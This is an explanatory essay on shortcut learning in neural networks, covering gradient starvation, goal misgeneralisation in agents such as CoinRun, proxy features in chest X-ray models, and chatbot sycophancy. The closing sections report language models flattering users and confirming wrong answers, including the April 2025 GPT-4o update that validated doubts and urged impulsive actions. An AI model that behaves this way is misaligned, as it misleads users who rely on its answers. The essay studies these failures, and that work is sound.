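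*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the image test to ten classes. The digits and photographs were again perfectly matched, and the network again relied mainly on the digits. The paper's theory suggests that when simple features are enough to fit the training set, a network can lose even the traces of other features it had at random initialisation.

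### Gradient starvation

A feature learned early can also stop the network from learning others. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is how strongly the output favours the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once the drain alone has brought m to 5, each X-ray has little more than 1 per cent of its original influence on the weights.

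In the linear model, the pull fades for both features at once, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A deep network may need many steps to learn to detect a collapsed lung, and if it learns to detect the drain first, little error remains to drive further learning. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their analysis, frequent features prevented the network from learning rarer ones that were just as informative. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second.

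Their best-known test used coloured digits, with the label depending on whether the digit was below five. Colour matched the label in 90 per cent of one training set and 80 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test set. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that identified every shape correctly and ignored colour would score 75 per cent. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent on the test set. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the error signal from vanishing, raised this to 68.4 per cent.

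The penalised network had still learned the colours, and it scored 9.4 per cent on blank coloured images, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned the shapes. This result depends partly on tuning, since Pezeshki and colleagues chose their settings using the test environment, where colour no longer matched the label. Their training data also contained many separating cases. In the linear model with an exact copy, the same penalty would change k but leave the drain with 90 per cent of the output.

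### Predictive features and available ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a feature can be strong. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the X-ray collection where the drain is always present, the drain and the lung are equally predictive, so only a difference in availability can lead the model to favour one over the other.

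Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties independently by generating data with two hidden features and amplifying one of them. When both features predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, nonlinear networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, for example at 85 per cent against 90, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard image network likewise relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive.

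Linear models showed almost no such bias in these experiments. Hermann and colleagues' two features were each wrong 10 per cent of the time and did not always err together, so a linear model could learn from their disagreements how much weight to give each. This is consistent with the derivation above, which concerns an exact copy that never disagrees with the feature it copies.

They also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on the mismatched images. A developer could try weakening a suspected proxy in the same way, but this only works for proxies the developer has already thought of. Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate in practice than in generated data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a proxy's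 measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label.

### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and it can end up appearing to aim for a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives the standard example. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so moving right (S) always brought the agent closer to the coin (C).

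The agent saw only pixels and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for it to memorise routes. It learned to play well. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward was correct throughout. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong goal.

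They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. This fits the threshold in Xu and colleagues' simulation, where a small break in the match was enough if training went on for long enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position instead. Agents that had seen coins only in the last 20 per cent of each level later collected them anywhere.

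Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents continued to head for the corner until the area was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are different goals, but an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese, so the penalty for using the proxy is small.

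It is less clear how completely the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. In the original study, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. In the replication, agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

One training set produced two different proxies in the same agent. The part that chose actions used "move right", while the part that estimated future reward used the end wall. The estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, away from the place it estimated to be best.

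### An agent that follows its partner

Langosco and colleagues built their environments to produce the failure, but Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent designed for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. For part of each episode, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could copy the route and remember it after the partner left.

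In training, the partner's route (S) was always the correct order (C). At test time, the researchers replaced this expert partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. But training had never required it to check the partner against those rewards, much as a language model fine-tuned only on users who are always right never has to check what they say.

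### Colour, shape and the random seed

So far, the feature the model uses has been fairly predictable, but chance can determine which it uses when features are about equally easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

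*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. An image reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow line is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it using either one. An agent that uses the green grid will also go for a green line, and one that uses the red grid will also go for a red line. Neither needs to represent "yellow". On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. The apparent choice between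 colour and shape was mostly an arbitrary choice between grids, although an agent's preference between the two lines explained only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trains a model once and studies it carefully may therefore learn little about what the same procedure would produce next time.

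Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite general tendency in another set of mazes. Their agents trained on one object at a time, such as a red cross, and then faced pairs of objects. Shape influenced their choices more than colour did. A rule such as "colour beats shape" is therefore not a safe way to predict which feature a network will use unless it has been tested in the environment concerned.

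### What pretraining changes

Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a large body of text or images. In the linear model, the weights then no longer start at zero. Suppose pretraining has left some weight v on the lung and none on the drain. Training still moves the weights only in the ratio 3 to 1, and with squared error it stops when the output reaches 1, so the lung keeps its initial weight v on top of what training adds.

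| Starting weight on the lung | Lung's share after training | Drain's share | Output for a collapsed lung with no drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.23 | +0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The trained model relies mainly on the lung if pretraining already supplies more than about 44 per cent of the required output. At a starting weight of 1 there is no error left, so the model never learns the drain, and gradient starvation works in the developer's favour. But v measures how much the lung already affects the answer to this particular question. A pretrained model may be able to recognise a collapsed lung and still start with v near zero, because nothing yet connects that ability to the output. Pretraining can also help by making the lung more available (a larger b), or hurt by making the drain more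 available.

Earlier evidence suggested that pretraining alone was not enough to keep a model from using the proxy. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on a large photograph collection were still sensitive to how available the background was. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each example had exactly two unknowns, so every answer came after a question to the user. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2 it asked for the value of 6. It learned this behavior from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

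*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model fine-tuned on 4,038 restaurant reviews, selected so that every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict a positive review when the ambiance came up. Language models can generally tell praise from complaint, so being able to detect the intended cause did not ensure that the model used it. The excluded combinations, positive reviews that don't mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do, supplied 4,279 test cases that separate ambiance from sentiment.

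Text also contains many proxies at once. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on synthetic data. It distinguishes three things a model might learn instead of the task: the exact wording of the prompts, a link between certain words and a subject area, or a link between sentence structure and a subject area. Removing a suspicious word would leave the link between sentence structure and subject area in place.

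Brown and Young's maze experiments offer direct evidence that what a model learns first can affect which features it relies on later. They trained agents to reach one object and then trained them further on another. Features rewarded in the first stage still influenced the agents after the second, even when they were no longer rewarded. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to rely on it more and learned the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result substantially. This supports training the model to use the intended cause first, but a proxy learned first would persist in the same way.

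Another option is to restrict what fine-tuning can change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method, GRASP, that looks for an internal factor that merely accompanies the task in the fine-tuning data, then removes the part of each update that would make the model rely on it more. GRASP reduced bias on three datasets without harming task performance. The paper also treats emergent misalignment as a case of learning a proxy. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. If the factor is an exact copy of the intended cause, GRASP has to rely on an assumption or on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

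The clearest improvement came from data in which the proxy pointed to the wrong answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that take images and text on a varied set of such examples. Their accuracy rose even on proxies that were not in the fine-tuning set, so the models had learned something more general than a list of features to ignore. Fine-tuning only on misleading examples made the models worse on ordinary images. Adding ordinary images to the fine-tuning set recovered much of that loss but gave up some of the gain on misleading examples.

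## How has this happened in medical imaging?

Many of the best-documented cases of reliance on a proxy come from medical imaging, partly because researchers can retest a published model on X-rays from another hospital. In the case closest to full screening off, from the first months of COVID-19, developers got their COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays from different sources. Chest drains also cause problems in real X-ray collections, but there they only partly screen off the collapsed lung.

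### COVID-19 X-rays from two repositories

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few COVID-19 X-rays were public, so the groups combined a source of only positive images with a source of only negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same method to find out what such networks learn.

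Their positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negatives came from ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two repositories therefore matched the diagnosis exactly. The repository S determines the label Y, so I(Y;C|S) = 0 however clearly the disease shows in the lungs. The images carry only traces of the repository, such as the style of their lettering, and some images may lack a given trace. DeGrave and colleagues therefore call this confounding "near worst-case".

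The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two repositories but lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset from Spain. The Allen School (2021), the authors' department at the University of Washington, reports the same figure for the published version.

The Spanish dataset's 96,270 negative X-rays came from PadChest and its 1,596 positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+, both from the Valencia region and published by a shared research team. DeGrave and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on it to have fewer proxies available, but these networks also scored highly on held-out images and poorly on the first dataset. The two repositories still differed in that PadChest covered one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ several, and they covered different years, during which imaging techniques may have changed.

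*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports an even larger drop. Its network learned to tell apart COVID-19 images from a German source and images of other pneumonias from ChestX-ray14. It scored perfectly on held-out images from those sources, although only ten of these showed COVID-19. On other sources its AUC was 0.38. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the traces the network had learned pointed to the wrong diagnosis more often than not. The perfect score was itself a warning, because probably no one could separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias perfectly by the lungs alone.

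For comparison, another network was trained on images from the Henry Ford hospitals in the United States, with positives and negatives drawn from the same hospitals over the same months. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from those hospitals and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. These scores are well below perfect, and at its fixed threshold the network detected only about half of the cases, but the internal test gave a fair estimate of its performance elsewhere.

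### Other explanations for the drop

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital without having relied on a proxy, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations. Large networks might be more prone to learning irrelevant details, so the researchers tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. Neither change reduced the loss of accuracy. Having the network predict only COVID-19, instead of 15 conditions at once, did not reduce it either.

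DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because "COVID-19 positive" meant something different in the two datasets. Authors tend to publish X-rays that show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. Even a network that had learned the real signs of disease would miss such patients. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes proxies the most likely explanation but doesn't show which ones the networks used.

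### What the networks responded to

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, sometimes picked out the lungs. They also frequently picked out arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the markers that label the patient's left or right side, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into images that resembled the positive ones, and vice versa. The method also requires that converting an image and then converting it back restores the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the two sets. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. The COVID-19 networks reliably predicted the opposite diagnosis for the converted images.

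So the generators had changed most of what the networks relied on, but had changed the lungs and the markers together. To separate their effects, DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

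Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so the researchers compared the effects of these changes with those of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. None of the random patches had a larger effect in the positive image (p = 0.000999, or 1/1,001), and four did in the negative image (p = 0.005). Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57, also a larger effect than all but four of 1,000 random patches.

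The marker swap is close to do(S=s), so it is much stronger evidence than a saliency map that the marker affected the output. However, these figures come from individual images and don't measure what share of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that many different models can fit the same published description because training is partly random. The team therefore built and audited hundreds. The results depended heavily on the data and little on the architecture. The team mainly advised that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports later work with detector models that also found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes in COVIDx, an early public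 collection.

The harm to patients was probably small because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for diagnosis or only for research.

### Proxies that travel between hospitals

The external test exposed these networks because markers and annotations differed from one dataset to the next. An external test can miss proxies that stay the same across datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, about as well on external images as on internal ones. If men tested positive more often than women at every hospital, inferring sex would also raise a network's accuracy on the external test, so the test would not expose the proxy. Patient positioning, which the COVID-19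 networks did use, differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets.

They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This rough estimate attributes the half of performance that was lost on external data to proxies that did not work there, and assumes that proxies that still worked account for some of the rest.

Using such a proxy is not always a mistake. DeGrave gives the example of a network that predicts a higher risk of COVID-19 because a patient appears elderly. This is "not wrong per se", because the disease was more common in older patients, but a doctor would expect the result to reflect the lungs. A doctor who already knows the patient's age and treats the result as independent evidence from the lungs will count age twice.

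### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors drain many collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) but treat others by observation or surgery, so drains in archived X-rays match the diagnosis imperfectly. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) counted drains in 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. They found a drain in 73.3 per cent of the 1,476 images with a collapsed lung and in 13.1 per cent of the 4,782 without one.

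About one image in six in that collection is a separating case, so the screening is far from complete, but the drain is still a strong proxy. Labeling an image "collapsed" whenever it contains a drain would give an AUC of (0.733 + 0.869)/2 = 0.80, where 0.733 is the share of images with a collapse that have a drain and 0.869 is the share of images without a collapse that have no drain. CheXNet, a well-known network trained on ChestX-ray14, scored between 0.72 and 0.82 on the same images, depending on the size of the collapse, so a drain detector that used no information from the lungs could have done about as well.

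Rudolph and colleagues then tested CheXNet on cases where the drain and the diagnosis disagreed, comparing collapsed lungs without drains to uncollapsed lungs with them. Its AUC was 0.59 for collapses under 1 cm, 0.48 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.55 for larger ones, which is close to guessing. When they compared collapsed lungs with drains to uncollapsed lungs without them, so that the proxy agreed with the diagnosis, its AUC reached 0.875. The share of collapses with a drain was roughly the same for every size, which counts against the explanation that the drained collapses were larger and easier to see.

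Other researchers have found smaller gaps by changing only the positive images. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Stanford's CheXpert collection and had two data science students label drains in the test images. They wanted to check the large gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found in ChestX-ray14. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) compared several systems on 3,062 Munich X-rays.

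| Study and test | AUC, all or mixed positives | Positives with drains | Positives without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

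The two rows for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe the same networks tested at the original hospital and at another one. On positives with drains, the networks scored 0.81 at the new hospital, the same as on the mixed test at the original hospital. A developer whose external test contained mostly treated patients would therefore have seen no drop. More training data of the same kind helped only a little. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap between positives with and without drains at the original hospital narrowed from 10 points to 8.

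These gaps matter because patients without drains are the ones whose collapsed lungs still need to be detected. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency X-rays, none of which showed drains or other foreign material that could help it. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the combined judgement of radiology residents and 0.84 for that of non-radiology residents. CheXNet's developers had originally reported 0.89.

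One proposed use of such networks is to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. In Rueckel and colleagues' hospital, a report on a collapsed lung took an hour and a half on average, although an experienced radiologist can read the image in a minute or two. A network that relied on drains would tend to move treated patients to the front of the queue and leave untreated ones waiting.

The drain is real clinical information, and a radiologist would be right to take it into account when reading the lungs. In Rudolph and colleagues' collection, 63 per cent of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 9 per cent of those without.

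Rueckel and colleagues reduced their network's reliance on drains by having annotators outline the collapsed area in training images and training the network to locate the collapse as well as report it. They had outlines for about half of the positive images used to train Algorithm 1 and all of those used to train Algorithm 2. For collapses larger than 1 cm, drains no longer made a significant difference to Algorithm 2's results. The outlines may not fully explain this improvement, because Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from additional hospitals. Some of its training images came from the hospital that supplied the test images, and these included collapsed and uncollapsed lungs, both with and without drains.

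A simpler remedy is to leave out every image with a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems built this way, also using images with the collapses marked, and both achieved an AUC above 0.94. The test images had no drains either, so these scores at least measure performance on untreated patients, the relevant group. This remedy needs enough untreated cases. If every collapsed lung in a collection had a drain, no positives would remain.

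### Hospital identity and pneumonia

A drain is visible in the image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a proxy that is harder to see, the hospital where the X-ray was taken. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and from both together, then tested them on images from those two sources and from Indiana University.

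*Neural network trained to interpret chest x-rays*, a news summary of the study, reports that the network trained on 42,396 Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on held-out images from the same hospital, 0.717 on images from the NIH and 0.756 on images from Indiana. The drop at the NIH is clear. The Indiana estimate is much less certain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.674 to 0.838), so the network may have done as well there as at Mount Sinai.

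If a dataset merges X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, a network can predict the diagnosis better by recognising the hospital. To measure how much this helps, Zech and colleagues built a trivial model that ranked X-rays only by how common pneumonia was at the hospital they came from. They added this check after outside review, according to their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

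In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, 300 with pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A model that gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low score has an AUC of 0.78 on the merged test set, but only 0.5 within each hospital. Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital therefore reveals this proxy, even though both hospitals supplied the training data.

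A disease's prevalence at a hospital is also legitimate information, and a doctor may reasonably suspect pneumonia more readily where it is more common. But prevalence doesn't help to decide which of that hospital's patients have the disease. Hospital identity also may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. *Neural network trained to interpret chest x-rays* notes that Zech and colleagues could not fully determine what besides prevalence had lowered the external scores, though they suspected other characteristics of hospitals and departments.

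### Predicting diet from knee X-rays

In all these cases the image contained at least some evidence of the disease, so it is hard to tell how much of a score came from the proxy. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this problem by choosing labels that could not plausibly be read from a knee. They trained small standard networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

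Neither score is high, but the image doesn't contain the intended cause, so any score reliably above 0.5 must come from something else that correlates with diet. The dataset contained more than 25,000 X-rays, and networks could also use them to predict a patient's sex and race, the clinic and the manufacturer of the machine, according to ZME Science. Diet could easily vary with several of these. For example, beer drinking differs between men and women, and eating habits differ between regions. The networks may therefore have picked up real facts about the patients without relying on any effect of beer on the knee.

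Hill and colleagues had little success removing the proxies by processing the images first. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, and when the researchers prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored, Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. A developer therefore can't count on solving the problem by finding and deleting one proxy. Surprising discoveries from medical images also become harder to believe, because a network's ability to predict a new attribute is weak evidence that the anatomy reveals it.

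### More recent datasets and how often researchers check

X-rays still carry easily detected traces of the dataset they came from. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four large public collections an X-ray came from. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but the network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.993 out of 1. All the X-rays were taken from the same direction, so the network did not need differences in view to tell the collections apart.

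They also trained seven kinds of network to recognise five conditions, or their absence, on each collection in turn. One network scored an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest, but only 0.814 on ChestX-ray14, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. No architecture performed consistently well across collections. Proxies probably explain only part of the drop. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, with different tools for different collections, and two radiologists who checked a sample from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR often disagreed with the labels. Even a network that read every X-ray correctly would therefore lose points. All seven were convolutional networks, an older design than many current foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data), so the results do not show how those models would perform.

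Developers can also create a proxy while preparing the images. They usually remove the skull digitally from brain scans before giving them to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* reports that this step improved accuracy but led the network to rely more on features such as brain volume. Volume is an established sign of the disease, so it counts as a proxy only if the developers wanted the network to detect something else, such as changes in the tissue itself. In that case, the higher accuracy would mislead them.

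Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report proxies nor test for them. They reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. Their conclusion is better read as a judgement about the field than as a measured rate, because they were surveying methods for dealing with the problem.

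*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) found that 47 of 61 papers on early COVID-19 models tested them only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen used data from another source. That would catch a marker peculiar to one repository, but could still miss a proxy, such as the patient's sex, that works the same way in both places.

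## How does agreeing with the user replace being right?

Chatbot developers collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who cannot check an answer can still see whether it sounds confident and whether it fits what the user believes. If agreeable answers win more often than their accuracy justifies, the chatbot learns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

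The hypothetical rater in the earlier example looked only at agreement. Real raters also reward correctness, so agreement only partly screens off correctness in real preference data. It fully screens off correctness in a small arithmetic dataset that researchers built, in which the user is never wrong.

### What raters reward

The standard evidence on raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which used 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data that Anthropic researchers had published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and fit with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3 per cent of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

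With the other features held fixed, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But raters also favoured truthful answers, so correctness still carried information about the label after accounting for agreement, and I(Y;C|S) > 0. Both effects were small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and a shift from 50 to 56 per cent amounts to only 0.01 bits. (GPT-4 judged truthfulness here, and a plausible falsehood could have fooled it as well as the rater.)

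In a second experiment, crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed a common misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic answer 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model chose the sycophantic answer 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its preference for agreement, because the unexplained corrections were as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and reward models also favour length and polish.

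Even a weak preference can matter a lot when training optimises for it. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and had a grader pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal grader that always preferred truthful answers picked a sycophantic one only about 25 per cent of the time, presumably when no truthful answer was available. So the preference model often picked a sycophantic answer when it could have picked a truthful one.

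Preference data are only one cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning also contribute. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied systems in which several language models exchange answers. They found that a false consensus could turn correct answers into incorrect ones at rates of 44 to 98 per cent. Models that had only been pretrained showed the same pattern as their instruction-tuned versions, and the later training partly reduced it.

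### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

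The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

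Before release, offline evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the metrics for such user trials include thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal. This is a case of held-out labels repeating the training error. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive user results.

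Later models seem to have improved. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The user's phrasing also mattered. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements of the same claim scored 24 percentage points higher, and "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe". Having the model turn the statement into a question first worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The prompts concerned matters without a clear factual answer, such as hobbies and relationships, so the study could not measure how often deference to the user displaced a correct answer.

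### A user who is always right

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a dataset in which agreeing with the user always means giving the correct answer. It consists of problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples, the user asks for the answer. In the rest, the user proposes an answer, which is always correct, and asks for confirmation.

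In one training example from a later version of the dataset, the user suggests that the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The target response begins by praising the user's reasoning. It then divides 192 by 160, which leaves a remainder of 32, and 160 by 32, which leaves no remainder, and confirms that the answer is 32.

Let C be the true GCD, S the number the user proposes and Y the number in the target response. All three are equal in every such example, so I(Y;C|S) = 0 and there are no separating cases. The verdict on the user's answer is even less informative, because it is always "correct" and has zero entropy. A model that always agrees fits the verdict as well as one that checks the answer first. Agreeing is also easier to learn, because the praise comes first and the model must give its verdict before writing out any calculation.

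To test what a model has learned, the researchers have the user propose a wrong answer. Azarbal and colleagues counted agreement as sycophantic only if the model could answer the same question correctly when asked directly, which rules out ignorance. After training, Gemma 2B, a small open model, was better at GCD problems and calculating remainders. It also confirmed more wrong answers, both about GCDs and on topics absent from the training data, including capital cities and medical advice. The increase was larger for mathematics than for those two topics.

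*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports that several larger open models, after fine-tuning on only about 20 examples, agreed with wrong users 77.6 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. The average excludes runs in which training failed to produce sycophancy, so it overstates how reliably the data have this effect. The wide variation is unsurprising because the training data do not determine how to treat a wrong user.

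Adding separating cases helps if they are close enough to the task. Azarbal and colleagues added examples in which the assistant rejected false claims about capital cities, but these did not protect the model on GCD problems. Only corrections of wrong GCD answers did. (Synthetic data that assign users' opinions independently of the truth also supply separating cases.)

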